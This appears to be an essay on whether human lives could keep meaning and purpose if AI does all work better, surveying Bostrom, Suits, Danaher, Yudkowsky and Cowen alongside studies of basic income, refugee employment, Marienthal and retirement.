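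A commenter on Astral Codex Ten doubts the comparison for a different reason. It assumes that people's lives today don't greatly lack purpose, and the commenter thinks they do. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) also warns against taking the present as a standard. Gregory Conti fears that AI will destroy the opportunities for achievement through which people develop their abilities and find a vocation. The paper replies that leisure does not guarantee a meaningful life, but neither does economic necessity.

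If so, the loss would be very uneven. In the Mindscape interview, Danaher says that people like him, who do creative work with a lot of freedom, are probably the most attached to their jobs. Many others already get most of their purpose from family, community work and hobbies. Lederman writes in Life & Letters that scientists were heroes in his childhood home and discoveries were the grand prizes of life. Most of those who write about this problem are scholars. They have more to lose from severance than most people do, so they may overestimate how bad it would be for everyone else.

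Bostrom himself questions premise 1. He suggests that people could turn towards the good simply by loving and appreciating the good around them, and asks why this would not be enough for a meaningful life. His utopia would contain more to appreciate than the present world. This is the most far-reaching reply because, if it is right, people could have meaningful lives even if machines did everything. Astral Codex Ten supports it with the example of scholars who spend their lives on great books, since nobody thinks their lives are meaningless. But these scholars usually also teach and write, so it is hard to tell how much of the meaning comes from appreciation alone.

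In a review of Bostrom's book, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton complains that Bostrom does not systematically defend his theory of meaning against its rivals. Bostrom also suggests that even if lives in utopia had less meaning, intense pleasure and beauty might make up for it. In this reply, he grants the argument's conclusion and denies only that it would make life worse overall. Hammerton notes that Bostrom would need a way to weigh meaning against other goods to establish this, and that Bostrom does not offer one.

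### What only a particular person can supply

Premise 3 is false if some results depend on who brings them about. If Anna breaks a promise to her brother, a machine may write a better apology than she could, but it cannot apologise in her place. Astral Codex Ten notes that nobody can build a robot to fast for them on Yom Kippur. If a grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, only they can fulfil that wish.

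Art may be another case. Cowen thinks that AI will be better at solving problems in logic, but that people will still find special meaning in Hegel's philosophy or a Taylor Swift love song because it came from a human. Danaher makes the same point in the Mindscape interview, where he says that people value even a perfect copy of a painting less than the original.

Wanting a particular person is different from wanting any human. Chace reports that Bostrom suggests some jobs might survive because customers want a conscious being to do them, but warns that conscious machines could then take those jobs too. If Anna's brother wants her to visit, though, a conscious machine would not be a substitute, because it would not be Anna. The purpose she gets from visiting also does not depend on pay. Economists disagree about whether human services will keep a large share of income, but her visit can matter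 to her brother even if nobody would pay for it.

This reply would hold even in a post-instrumental world, but only for parts of life such as apologies, promises, friendship, family and worship. It leaves medicine and most of science to the machines. A child may want her own father even if a robot would be a more skilful parent, but Bostrom points out that raising children could fill only a small part of a very long life. The reply also depends on what other people want. If Anna's brother comes to prefer the company of an AI, her visits will matter less. Astral Codex Ten raises a similar doubt about worship, suggesting that going to church might feel like doing one's taxes if superintelligent people could work out which religion was true and exactly what each ritual achieved.

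People might also have to keep running politics themselves. Cowen expects AIs to become better than people at debating which institutions are legitimate, but he does not think people will let them settle the question. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) makes a related argument about education, that people who can delegate most of what they learned to produce will still need to learn how to set goals, give reasons, challenge a machine's work and refuse it. Brain editing could replace language lessons more easily than it could replace this kind of learning. Installed Japanese would be as useful as learned Japanese, but a woman who woke up with new political convictions would not have thought them through.

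### Cowen's surfeit of meaning

Cowen thinks the debate starts too far in the future. In his DeepMind talk, he predicted that people will have a "surfeit of meaning" for a long time because they will have to rebuild all their institutions around AI. He called this the most ambitious task humanity has ever undertaken and said it could go badly. His example was Buffalo, New York, which he said has beautiful buildings from before 1940 and mostly ugly ones from after the Second World War.

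Some people at AI companies expect the rebuilding to take a year or two. Cowen thinks this is very wrong because it involves people, who are slow. Americans needed 40 years to distribute electricity well, though he expects AI to take less time. Meanwhile, he expects many people to work gathering data for AIs and taking part in experiments, and others to travel abroad to help countries adopt AI in a way they can accept. He imagines Peruvians who want to preserve part of their way of life and would rather explain this to a human, even if an AI could do the job better.

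He expects AI to bring more leisure eventually, but at 64, he does not think he will live to see it unless AI greatly extends his life. For now, AI has made him busier because learning to use it early has such large benefits.

Cowen denies that premise 3 will hold over the next few decades, because he thinks the world will not be post-instrumental then. His reply does not show that people would have a purpose in a post-instrumental world, and he allows that in some very distant future they might just play the flute or pet a sheep. The surfeit could end soon if people are doing the rebuilding because AIs cannot, given how quickly AI is improving, but it could last much longer if they are doing it because they want other people to run their institutions.

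Some of what Cowen describes is also closer to pressure than to purpose. He says new AI models now come out so often that he sometimes wishes the companies would wait a week, and that an 18-year-old has to work hard just to avoid falling behind. People can exhaust themselves trying to keep up without thinking the effort is worthwhile. Some people would also have no place in this competition. Cowen expects the people he calls "AI maniacs" to do well, and considers a future in which two-thirds of London's conventional high achievers lose their positions within 20 to 25 years. Lucas Scripter's *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (2026) treats the transition itself as a source of existential challenges.

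Chace doubts that a post-instrumental world will ever arrive, because every problem people have solved so far has revealed several new ones. Even if that pattern continues, new problems would not give people a purpose in Metz's sense if machines solved them first.

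## What could give life purpose when machines do everything better

Bostrom answers the redundancy argument with five things that could still have value when nobody needs human effort. The Independent reports that he calls them "five rings of defence". They are hedonic valence (pleasure), experience texture (rich experience), autotelic activity (activity for its own sake), artificial purpose (goals people adopt to have something to strive for) and sociocultural entanglement (ties to other people and to a culture). Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, describes Bostrom's suggestions as answers for people with increasingly strict ideas about what counts as cheating.

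One of Bostrom's examples is climbing Mount Everest, which nobody needs to do even now. Suppose Ingrid wants to climb it in a world where a machine could carry her to the top in minutes, rebuild her body so she could run up, or pull her out of any crevasse she fell into.

### Pleasure and rich experience

Hedonic valence is how good or bad an experience feels. A machine could stimulate Ingrid's brain directly, called wireheading, and give her all the joy of the summit while she lay in bed. Anyone who found nothing better to do in utopia could at least feel wonderful this way. According to Alexander, Bostrom asks readers not to dismiss wireheading. It sounds squalid because its nearest equivalents today are drugs and pornography, but a good version might combine a parent's joy at the birth of a first child with Einstein's excitement at glimpsing relativity.

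But Ingrid wanted to climb a mountain, and she has not left her bedroom. In *High Challenge*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that people can care about things outside their own minds. A man may want the woman he loves to be a real person and not a lifelike chatbot, even if he could never tell the difference. Pleasure may still be worth having, but it cannot satisfy a wish like that or give Ingrid the climb she wanted.

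Ingrid could also try to stop wanting a purpose. Bostrom mentions in passing that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and a reviewer on the blog Bayesian Investor finds this a stronger argument than his main ones. A person who no longer wanted a purpose would have no problem to solve. Yudkowsky isn't persuaded, because he does not want to become more passive and suspects that nirvana mostly sounds good when people first hear about it. The disagreement is partly one of temperament. The reply works for people who can stop wanting a purpose, and there may be many of them, but it doesn't help Ingrid while she still wants one.

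Experience texture refers to what an experience contains. A machine could give Ingrid sharper senses and a geologist's knowledge of how the rock got there, then take her up for the sunrise. In The Independent's account, Bostrom hopes that enhanced minds could appreciate natural beauty or quantum physics in new ways. But someone who lived for thousands of years might run out of things that interested her. Bostrom is unsure whether the supply of possible art would run out, but he suggests that people could learn to enjoy finer and finer distinctions. He adds that some pleasures do not depend on novelty, so a cup of tea on a 200th birthday may be as good as one a century earlier.

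He is probably right about tea, and perhaps about sunrises too. Ingrid is still a passenger, though, and she wanted to do something.

### Climbing as a game

An autotelic activity is one that people do for its own sake. If Ingrid climbs because she enjoys climbing, a machine's superior skill doesn't threaten her purpose, since having the machine climb for her would take away what she wanted. But it is hard to enjoy climbing without caring where it leads. A dangerous icefall is interesting largely because the climber is trying to get past it. So Ingrid needs a goal, even if she has no use for the result. She decides to reach the summit on foot, which gives her an artificial purpose. Hammerton notes that AI could also design such goals for people, with challenges that stretch their enhanced abilities.

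The philosopher Bernard Suits had already worked out how goals of this kind function. Suits (1978), in *The Grasshopper*, rejects Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that no definition covers all games, and defines playing a game as "a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His full definition has four parts:

- The prelusory goal is a state of affairs that people can describe without mentioning the game, such as Ingrid standing on the summit.
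- The lusory means are the methods the rules allow, such as boots, ropes and ice axes.
- The constitutive rules forbid more efficient methods, such as a helicopter.
- The lusory attitude is the player's willingness to accept those rules because they make the activity possible. A woman who walks up only because she cannot afford the helicopter is not playing.

Suits, quoted in The Marginalian (2026), observes that people normally think it irrational to put needless obstacles in their own way, but a game cannot exist without them. He also separates the prelusory goal, such as being on the summit, from winning, which means getting there within the rules. A machine can put Ingrid on the summit, but it cannot win for her. This is a good answer to the claim that effort makes no difference when people could have an equally good result without it, because in a game they could not.

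Suits thought games mattered a great deal, though his definition of a game does not show that winning matters. His hero is the grasshopper of Aesop's fable, who defends play against the ants' devotion to work and imagines a utopia that consists of playing games. According to Research Outreach (2020), the definition matters mainly for what it adds to the larger question of the ideal of existence. Later scholars have been less interested in the utopia. In *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, Mitchell finds that game researchers who cite Suits's book often use only the short definition.

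Alexander doubts that sport would stay interesting in a deep utopia. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody fully understands talent or training. Suppose a computer could read a lifter's genes, prescribe the perfect training and predict exactly how much he would lift in two years. A few people with the best genes would compete to follow their programmes most exactly, and one would lose his chance of winning because he missed a session for his mother's funeral. Similarly, Ingrid could learn from a machine before she left home that she would turn back 300 metres below the summit.

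A forecast like that would ruin the suspense and might well persuade Ingrid to stay at home, but she can decline to ask for it. Even if she knew she would succeed, she would still have to climb the mountain. Yudkowsky thinks a race needs a real chance of losing, by which he means that no outside agent has chosen the winner. He does not mind if physics already determines the result. Alexander himself admits that team games would be harder to predict, and that a model giving one baseball team a 78.6 per cent chance of winning is no worse than the betting models people have now. People still play chess and Go against each other although machines play far better.

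Alexander's worry about bodies is more serious. If athletes can buy robot bodies, the richest one gets the best body and wins. If they keep biological bodies, parents can still choose their children's genes. He thinks fair competition would require something like a surveillance state, and that people would struggle even to define an unfair advantage. Sports already draw arbitrary lines, such as weight classes, and Suits's definition requires only that the players accept them. But someone has to check that the players follow the rules. Enforcement hardly matters when Ingrid climbs alone, because she would cheat only herself, but the difficulty of enforcement could end professional sport.

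### Danaher's two utopias

Danaher builds on Suits, but he first considers an alternative to a life built around games. In what he calls a cyborg utopia, people would fuse with their machines and become capable enough to go on making discoveries and helping others. He doubts this option because the technology may come too late or never, and because, if it did work, it might draw people back into work, which he wants them to escape. The summary of *Automation and Utopia* also warns of ethical risks. His objection about work will persuade only those who share his low opinion of it, since a doctor who wants above all to cure people, for example, would be delighted to keep doing so.

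Danaher prefers a virtual utopia, in which people leave the important tasks to machines and spend their lives on games, family and friends. The word "virtual" is slightly misleading, because this life doesn't require virtual reality headsets. He adds to Suits's definition the condition that a game must be trivial, meaning that success in it serves no higher purpose. Ingrid's climb would be trivial in this sense even though the mountain is solid and she might lose her toes. The skills, friendships and pain in a game are all real. Danaher also uses the condition to reject the historian Yuval Noah Harari's idea that religion is already a virtual reality game in which people score points to get into heaven, since believers do not think salvation is trivial. A pointless job is not a game either, because someone who loses it may end up destitute.

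Danaher's best argument for this life is that people could practise a craft without having to sell what they make. A blacksmith who makes swords for a living has to think about what sells, which can mean sacrificing skill to mass production. Machines can already make swords more efficiently, so smithing would be a game today if some smiths did not do it for money. A smith who did not need the money could concentrate on doing it well. Danaher also borrows from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who held that virtues make sense only within particular activities. A person can be a courageous soldier or a courageous footballer, but not simply courageous. If that is right, Ingrid's courage on Everest is as real as anybody's. Danaher relies less on an argument from Hannah Arendt, who ranked creative action among other people above the labour of staying alive. He also defends idleness, arguing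 that people who need nothing from a market are freer to choose how they live.

Critics will say that people who leave science and the relief of suffering to machines have a lesser life. Danaher replies that lives contain different mixtures of goods, which are hard to rank. He also cites Suits's argument that people who did nothing but play games must have abolished want and suffering, so their world would be about as good as a world can be. But the absence of suffering could explain all of that goodness, without the games adding anything. Danaher's moral reply is more convincing. If self-driving cars are safer, someone who insists on driving endangers other people for his own satisfaction, and the same would apply to many other activities. This gives people a good reason to let machines take over, though they might still lose something.

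Danaher opens his essay with the hikikomori, roughly half a million young Japanese who have shut themselves away at home. He does not recommend their way of life, and he expects people without jobs to have more time for each other. He accepts that some game players would chase fame as they now chase money, but argues that removing the economic pressure would still be an improvement even if the pressure to seek fame remained.

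### How much help is too much

Yudkowsky also values games, but he does not think they are enough. In a series of blog posts called Fun Theory, he tries to work out what kind of future people would want to live in. In his summary of the series, *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky (2009) says people should face hard challenges, grow stronger and cleverer over time, and do things that have lasting consequences. He writes that one great video game after another does not make a life story. By this standard, Ingrid's climb is worth more if she trains ten years for it and it changes what she does afterwards.

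Yudkowsky makes fun of the idea that easier is better. In his parody, machines do all the work and people play computer games. Some games are too hard, so people use programs to help them play, until everyone ends up staring at a screen that says "YOU WIN". He would rather replace bad work with good work than get rid of work. But he makes an exception where only the result counts. If a researcher has spent twenty years looking for a cure for cancer and a superintelligence offers her one, she should take it, because the suffering of even one patient outweighs any fun she might have had finding it herself. So he would agree with Danaher that nobody should keep a serious problem unsolved to give people something to do.

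In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky identifies two ways help can go wrong. It can be so strong that a person's choices no longer affect the outcome, or people can rely on it so completely that they stop trying. Suppose an AI wants a man to have at least $1,000,000 and predicts that he will earn $999,750, so it gives him $250. The gift is small, but if the AI would have made up any shortfall, he would have had a million dollars however hard he worked. Now suppose it gives him $1,000,000 at the start, regardless of his earnings. He ends up with $1,999,750, and every dollar he earned made him a dollar richer. Yudkowsky favours the view that the second approach interferes less, even though it gives him more.

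Suppose Ingrid is climbing Everest, and a machine would calm the wind whenever she was about to fail. Her success is guaranteed, even if the machine never has to act. A rope that hangs there for everyone may help her more, but she still has to climb it. Yudkowsky suggests that AI could give people a world with better rules, simple and stable enough to plan around, and then let them act without intervening.

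A rescue service is a more awkward case, because Ingrid may never call it. *Harmful Options* compares such help to a corridor in a video game that leads past all the enemies to the goal. Yudkowsky thinks a corridor that was always visible would make the game less fun even for players who never used it. He relies partly on research suggesting that more choice makes people less happy, but one commenter points to later research that found no significant effect. Another commenter complains that the ventilation shafts in *Deus Ex: Human Revolution* bypass almost every obstacle and undermine the rest of the game. A third, who plays *Skyrim* on a hard setting, is often tempted to make it easier but finds the harder game more satisfying. Alexander says climbers regard taking a helicopter to the summit as cheating. An easy way out seems to weaken a challenge without destroying it.

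Some people do not want the challenge. In *Local Ordinances of Fun*, Alicorn (2012) does not mind if others like to live by their own strength, but she objects to anyone enforcing it. She likes tools, and does not want to eat bugs for fifty years while she works out how to fire a cooking pot. One commenter replies that Yudkowsky's laws should help people notice flaws in proposed utopias, and that nobody should program an AI to impose them. Everyone would then be free to set their own level of difficulty. But if Ingrid can change hers halfway up an ice wall, she can again see an easy way out, as with the corridor.

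### Promises and rituals

Sociocultural entanglement covers purposes that come from ties to other people and to a tradition. The Independent gives the examples of caring for someone and making a gift by hand to express a feeling. Suppose Ingrid promised her dying father that she would carry his ashes up Everest herself. As with Anna's apology to her brother, no machine could do this for her. She would refuse a helicopter because of what her father asked, even if she hated climbing, so she is not playing a game in Suits's sense.

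Other ties would be weaker. Alexander describes a scheme in which one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, and has her brain altered if she can't make herself sad without help. The climber then has someone to save, and the woman has done some good by giving the climber a purpose. Alexander finds this gimmicky and suggests that playing for one's community in something like the World Cup would be more natural. The difference is probably whether anyone would want the result if nobody lacked a purpose. Football fans would still want their team to win, and Ingrid's father wanted his ashes on the mountain and wasn't trying to give her something to do.

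In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky makes a similar complaint about the Culture, the interstellar society in Iain M. Banks's novels. Its human citizens live at ease among superintelligent machines called Minds, and justify this life by the good their society does for less advanced civilisations. Yudkowsky argues that this work cannot give the humans a purpose, because a Mind could do it better and faster. He wants people to make their own destiny without the Minds' involvement, and to grow slowly into Minds themselves. A commenter doubts that everyone would go slowly. Among six billion people, somebody would want to become a Mind at once, and could then make everyone else's efforts superfluous. The commenter thinks it would be odd to hold that person back because the others were not ready.

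Rituals may be less secure. Alexander worries that settled answers would take the faith out of worship, and he points out that religion could not give life purpose if there turned out to be no god. He also asks how anyone could pray without unmet needs, or repent when a machine could edit out the urge to sin. These are good questions, but prayer can be thanks as well as a request, and many believers would presumably be glad to know they were right. The worry about settled answers does not apply to Ingrid's promise, because she already knows everything about it that matters.

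### Would people choose any of this?

Bostrom does not say which of these sources of value people would turn to. The economist Robin Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a reviewer who complains that the book surveys all possible answers and avoids the much harder task of making specific predictions. Hanson agrees that Bostrom mostly lists sensible possibilities, but he thinks people like us are quite unlikely to stay rich, peaceful and in full control for long. He also doubts that people in anything like this future would share Bostrom's values, which Hanson describes as those of left-wing academics in rich Western countries. Bostrom has little to say about honour, conquest or having countless descendants, all of which people in other times and places have badly wanted.

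Hanson is right that values will change, and nobody can say how. But of the wishes he mentions, honour would fit into Bostrom's scheme more easily than conquest, because people could win honour in a game, while conquest requires victims who have not agreed to take part.

Alexander proposes a different test, which is to write a story about people in a deep utopia whose lives readers would recognise as happy and meaningful. He can imagine some elements, such as sports, communities and rituals, but is not sure he could write the story. Bostrom's book contains several short stories, but apparently none are set in utopia.

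### Switching off the rescue

Suppose Ingrid feels that the climb would not count unless she could die on it. Bostrom mentions zones where people have suspended utopia and no machine will come to help. He does not develop the idea, but it is the only part of the book that Alexander liked without reservation. Alexander asks what should happen if a climber falls into a crevasse, changes her mind and screams for help. If the machines rescue her, she was never in much danger, but if they don't, they let her die while she begs to live, because of a decision she made when she was warm and safe. She could agree on a safe word in advance, but then she would have a rescue service again. Alexander leaves open whether zones without a safe word should be legal.

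Besides adding danger, these zones would make people need one another again. If Ingrid's partner falls and no machine will come, she has to pull him out herself, and her effort saves his life. The two of them created this need by going there, but mountaineers already go to dangerous places for no practical reason, and nobody thinks a rescue on Everest is pretend. This defence works only because both climbers agreed to the risk, so it would not justify leaving a disease uncured to give doctors something to fight.

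Alexander imagines going much further. People who regretted learning the truth about God could enter a zone where machines erased the knowledge and lowered their intelligence so they could not work it out again. Others could farm like the Amish and go hungry if the corn failed, or live for a century as Napoleon with no memory of utopia. Unlike Ingrid, who knows what she has agreed to, a man who believes he is Napoleon cannot ask to leave, so someone else has to decide when he should. Any children born to the farmers would not have agreed to live that way.

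Pleasure and rich experience would not require people to bind themselves like this, and no improvement in machines would threaten either. Activity for its own sake is nearly as safe, as long as people can resist easier ways of doing it. Artificial purpose is more fragile. Ingrid made her own rule against helicopters, so she can drop it as soon as the climb hurts, and the more she wants from the climb, the more firmly she has to commit to the rule. Her promise to her father holds her to it, because she cannot release herself and he is no longer there to release her. Climbers with partners, or with a village waiting for news of them, are in a similar position, so artificial purposes will probably last longer when people share them.

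Even a promise could stop giving Ingrid a purpose, though, because Bostrom expects human nature to become fully malleable. She could then ask a machine to remove her guilt about the ashes, or her wish to climb at all, and feel perfectly content afterwards. To keep any purpose for long, she would have to decide not to edit some of her wishes, and stick to that decision even on days when they made her miserable.

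## How people fare when income no longer depends on work

Bostrom and his critics can list purposes that would survive in a world run by machines, but they cannot say how many people would adopt one. Some evidence comes from studies of people who already live without working or receive money whether or not they work, including pensioners, refugees, Germans on a trial basic income and the unemployed of an Austrian mill town. None of these people lived in abundance, so the findings apply only indirectly to a world without scarcity.

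### Richer countries and meaningful lives

Money alone seems to make people more satisfied. Stevenson compares income per person with average life satisfaction in Gallup surveys from 2019 to 2021 and finds a correlation of about 0.8 across countries. Life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so each doubling adds about the same amount. A rise from $10,000 to $20,000 a year goes with the same gain as a rise from $100,000 to $200,000, so an extra dollar goes with ten times as much added satisfaction for the poorer person. The pattern is similar within each of the 25 largest countries, and Stevenson and her colleague Justin Wolfers have found no income above which satisfaction stops rising.

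If each doubling of income continued to raise satisfaction by the same amount beyond today's incomes, abundance could make people considerably more satisfied, but the gain would depend heavily on who got the money. Suppose ten people earn $50,000 each and their total income rises eightfold. If they share the increase equally, everyone's income doubles three times. If one person takes the whole increase, that person's income doubles about six times and the others' incomes stay the same, for an average of about 0.6 doublings. Average satisfaction therefore rises about five times as much when they share the increase equally.

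Economic growth has not reliably made Americans happier. The share who call themselves "not too happy" has risen since the early 1990s. Stevenson suspects this is partly because the gains went mostly to the rich, and partly because people became lonelier. Americans spent an average of 60 minutes a day with friends in 2003 and 20 minutes in 2020, and most of the decline came before the pandemic.

The psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener analyzed a Gallup survey of 132 countries and found that people in poor countries were more likely to say their lives had an important purpose or meaning. People in poor countries are also more religious, and the link between poverty and meaning disappeared once Oishi and Diener took religiosity into account.

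A comparison of countries that holds religiosity fixed doesn't quite show that wealth does no harm to meaning, though it is often read that way. If people become less religious because their country grows rich, then wealth reduces meaning by way of religion, and the comparison would hide that effect. A survey of many countries at one time can't show whether the wealth or the decline in religion came first.

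In Japan, richer people report slightly more ikigai, the sense that life is worth living, but income matters much less for ikigai than for life satisfaction. Volunteering and taking part in community life are much more closely linked to ikigai than income is, though people with a strong sense of purpose may also be more inclined to volunteer. Stevenson concludes that income by itself does very little for meaning. A larger income probably wouldn't replace the meaning people now get from their jobs.

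### Work or cash in a refugee camp

It is hard to tell how much people get from their jobs apart from the pay. Employed people are generally happier than unemployed people, but they also have more money, and unhappy people may find it harder to get a job. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, separated these explanations with an experiment among Rohingya refugees who had fled ethnic cleansing in Myanmar for camps in Bangladesh, where they have no legal right to work. Those in the study spent about eight waking hours a day on leisure such as napping or sitting idle, and 78 per cent screened positive for depression.

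The researchers randomly assigned 745 adults to three groups. The first group got a part-time job for eight weeks. About three days a week, they walked around their part of the camp four times a day and counted what their neighbours were doing, which took roughly two and a half hours. They earned about 450 taka ($5.30) a week, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*. The second group received the same amount for answering a weekly survey, and the third received 50 taka for the survey.

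Work raised an index of psychological wellbeing by 0.21 units compared with the third group. Cash raised it by 0.06, which could be chance. The workers' depression scores fell by 0.24 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary). For comparison, when the study began, refugees who had lost a loved one in the violence were 0.26 standard deviations more depressed than those who had not.

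At the end, the researchers asked the workers whether they would work another week without pay. According to the main text, 69 per cent were willing, while the paper's headline figure is that 66 per cent would give up pay to continue. About half of all the workers would even have turned down an easier task that paid 200 taka, roughly the average participant's savings.

This is the best evidence that work can be good for people apart from the income, though it is less clear why. Hussam and colleagues found little sign that the workers benefited from having company or from serving the community. The clearest change was that they felt more valuable to their families. Men's depression fell when they worked but rose slightly when they only received cash, whereas women improved moderately with either. Being a provider seems to have mattered, particularly to the men. If machines provided for every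 family, a father could no longer become more valuable to his own by bringing home a wage.

On the other hand, the job helped the workers even though the researchers had invented it for the experiment, which suggests that work need not be economically important to do someone good. But the workers believed that their counts would help aid organisations improve their services, so the experiment doesn't show that people would benefit from a job they knew to be useless.

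The refugees in the camp also had unusually bleak alternatives to work. They could not easily leave, study or start a business, and Hussam and colleagues warn against applying their results to other settings. Someone who would rather count neighbours without pay than sit in a tent might not choose that work if they could join a football club or go hiking in the mountains.

### Cash for people who already have jobs

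A trial in Germany gave 122 people, most of whom had work, 1,200 euros a month without conditions for three years from spring 2021, according to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) compares 107 of the recipients with 1,580 similar people who did not get the money. All of them were between 21 and 40, lived alone at the start and had a net income of 1,100 to 2,600 euros a month.

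Recipients' life satisfaction rose by 0.43 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, their mental health by 0.31 and their sense of purpose by 0.25. An improvement of 0.3 would move a person from the middle of the group to above about 62 per cent of it. The result for purpose is the least certain of the three. Recipients happened to start with a slightly lower sense of purpose than the comparison group, and without an adjustment for this the effect is only weakly significant. About half of the gap also came from a fall in the comparison group's sense of purpose.

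The recipients saved more than a third of the money, gave some to relatives and charities, travelled more, and spent an extra 1.3 hours a week with friends. They also felt more in control of their lives. Most of the benefit remained 18 months after the last payment, although their extra satisfaction with their income had largely gone. Bohmann and colleagues think people had used the three years to make lasting changes to their lives, such as building up savings or improving their situation at work.

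The recipients didn't stop working, however. Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2026), in *Basic Income and Labor Supply*, found no fall in employment, a small shift to part-time work that could be due to chance, and slightly more enrolment in training or education. The trial shows that people can do well when part of their income no longer depends on work, but it offers little evidence about life without work, because few 30-year-olds would give up a career for payments that end in three years.

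The largest comparable American trial, partly funded by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman, gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others $50 a month. The economist Eva Vivalt and her colleagues found that recipients of the larger sum worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group and spent much of that time on leisure. Their stress fell and their mental health improved in the first year, but both effects were gone by the second. Bohmann and colleagues note that the American results rule out a mental health gain of more than 0.028 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the German gain.

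Bohmann and colleagues put the difference down mainly to who controlled the money. An American recipient's household had three members on average, so the $1,000 had to go further, whereas each German could decide alone how to use 1,200 euros. The Americans were also poorer, only 58 per cent of them had a job at the start, and they had no universal health insurance. Bohmann and colleagues also suggest that working less may have cancelled out some of the benefit of the money. This is possible, but an hour or two a week is a small reduction, and the people who cut their hours presumably wanted the time.

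The German result may also somewhat overstate the benefit. It is based on 107 people, and other studies in rich countries have mostly found smaller effects. Swedes who won at least $100,000 in a lottery did not have better mental health afterwards, and their long-term life satisfaction rose by only 0.034 standard deviations for each $100,000. The Germans received 43,200 euros in total. A monthly payment may well do more good than a lump sum because people can plan around it, but a difference this large would be surprising.

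### Marienthal in 1931 and 2021

People who think idleness is bad for everyone usually cite Marienthal, a factory settlement south-east of Vienna whose textile mill closed in 1929. Researchers from Vienna studied it from November 1931 to May 1932, when unemployment affected about three-quarters of its families (Archives for the History of Sociology in Austria, *The Marienthal Study*). They collected 62 life histories, time sheets from 80 people and records on 478 families (Migrant Knowledge, 2020).

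The people of Marienthal had far more free time than before but did less with it. *Marienthal*, a 1933 book by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, reports that loans from the workers' library fell by 49 per cent in two years, even though the library had stopped charging for them. Subscriptions to the main socialist newspaper fell by 60 per cent despite a special rate for the unemployed. Subscriptions to a lighter paper fell by only 27 per cent, although it cost more than twice as much. The manager of the theatre club complained that he had to force people to act.

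Near the end of their stay, the researchers hid with a stopwatch and timed people crossing the main street. Men walked more slowly than women and stopped more often. The women still had households to run, so the researchers described them as unpaid rather than unemployed. In a 1939 summary, Oeser reported that the men had lost track of time and that 88 out of 100 carried no watch. He also reported that the researchers classified 23 per cent of the families as unbroken, 69 per cent as resigned and 8 per cent as broken.

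In Marienthal, a third of the Social Democratic Party's members left, and political fights became rarer. Many socialists had expected misery to make people rebel, as Vonnegut's redundant workers do when they smash the machines. Instead, people turned on one another in pettier ways. In 1930 and 1931 they sent the authorities 28 anonymous reports of neighbours supposedly working while on relief, up from 9 in the previous two years, and 21 of the 28 were false. Neighbours also brought soup to each other's children.

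But Marienthal was also very poor, with incomes averaging a quarter of normal wages. Families lived on bread, potatoes and coffee substitute, with horse meat on Sundays, and one seven-year-old missed eight days of school because he had no shoes. The poorest families were the most likely to give up. Unbroken families had about 34 schillings a month per adult, with children counted as fractions of an adult, while families in the two worst groups had 19 to 25. Jahoda and colleagues had no comparison town where people had lost their jobs but kept their incomes, so we can't tell how much of the apathy came from losing work and how much from poverty.

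Almost ninety years later, *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025) examined the effects of giving unemployed people work in the same place. From October 2020 to March 2024, a programme guaranteed a job to every resident of Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal, who had been out of work for at least nine months. After two months of training, people could refuse the job and keep their benefits, but nobody did. Most worked for a new social enterprise, in jobs such as carpentry, tailoring and gardening. A 60-year-old man who had sent out more than 600 applications in three years went to work documenting the history of Marienthal for the local museum.

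Kasy and Lehner matched the first 62 participants in pairs and randomly chose one of each pair to start work four months early. In February 2021, they compared the people who had jobs with those still waiting. On a scale from 0 to 1, wellbeing was 0.73 among the workers and 0.58 among the others. The workers also scored higher, by 0.68 to 0.57, on an index based on Jahoda's work on what people get from a job: money, daily structure, activity, contact with others, a shared purpose and recognition. Recognition and relief from financial strain improved clearly. Purpose, daily structure, depression and anxiety also improved, but too little to rule out chance. Ahammer, Halla and colleagues (2026), in *Reintegrating Older Long-Term Unemployed Workers*, likewise found that another Austrian job guarantee had no measurable short-run effect on health.

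The workers were also earning 392 euros a month more than the people still waiting, and Kasy and Lehner had no third group that received the money without a job. Their second survey partly addresses this problem. By February 2022, participants had only about 136 euros a month more than comparable unemployed people in nearby towns, but their lead on the index was at least as large as before. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2026), the version accepted for publication, puts the gain in income at 102 euros. The jobs therefore probably helped in ways that money would not have, but most questions drew answers from fewer than 50 participants, so it is hard to say how much.

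### Retirement

Retired people are the largest group living on a secure income without working, and they are generally satisfied with their lives. Their sense of purpose depends more on the jobs they left. Earlier studies found that retired people reported less purpose than workers, but people who are ill or already discouraged may retire sooner, which could explain the difference. To address this, Ayse Yemiscigil, Nattavudh Powdthavee and Ashley Whillans (2021) used the ages at which Americans qualify for a state pension, because many people retire then regardless of how they feel. They found that retirement increased the sense of purpose in a sample of about 8,000 Americans, and that the increase came from people of lower social status who had left jobs they disliked.

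Stevenson cites this result alongside research showing that workers with more marketable skills tend to find more meaning in their jobs. A surgeon may lose a great deal of meaning when she retires, while a man who has packed boxes for forty years gains free time.

In *Changing Identity* (2014), Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb followed Germans who went from long-term unemployment into retirement. These retirees' life satisfaction rose substantially, though their days hardly changed. People who retired from a job showed no such rise. The most likely explanation is that others expect an unemployed man of 62, but not a pensioner, to look for work. If that is right, much of the misery of unemployment comes from the shame of not meeting this expectation, and would lessen if the expectation changed.

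### The mice of Universe 25

Some people make a more drastic claim, that plenty itself destroys a society. They often cite Universe 25, an experiment by the American researcher John B. Calhoun. In July 1968, he put four pairs of mice into a pen about 2.6 metres square, with unlimited food and water, no predators, and 256 nest boxes that he estimated could house 3,840 mice.

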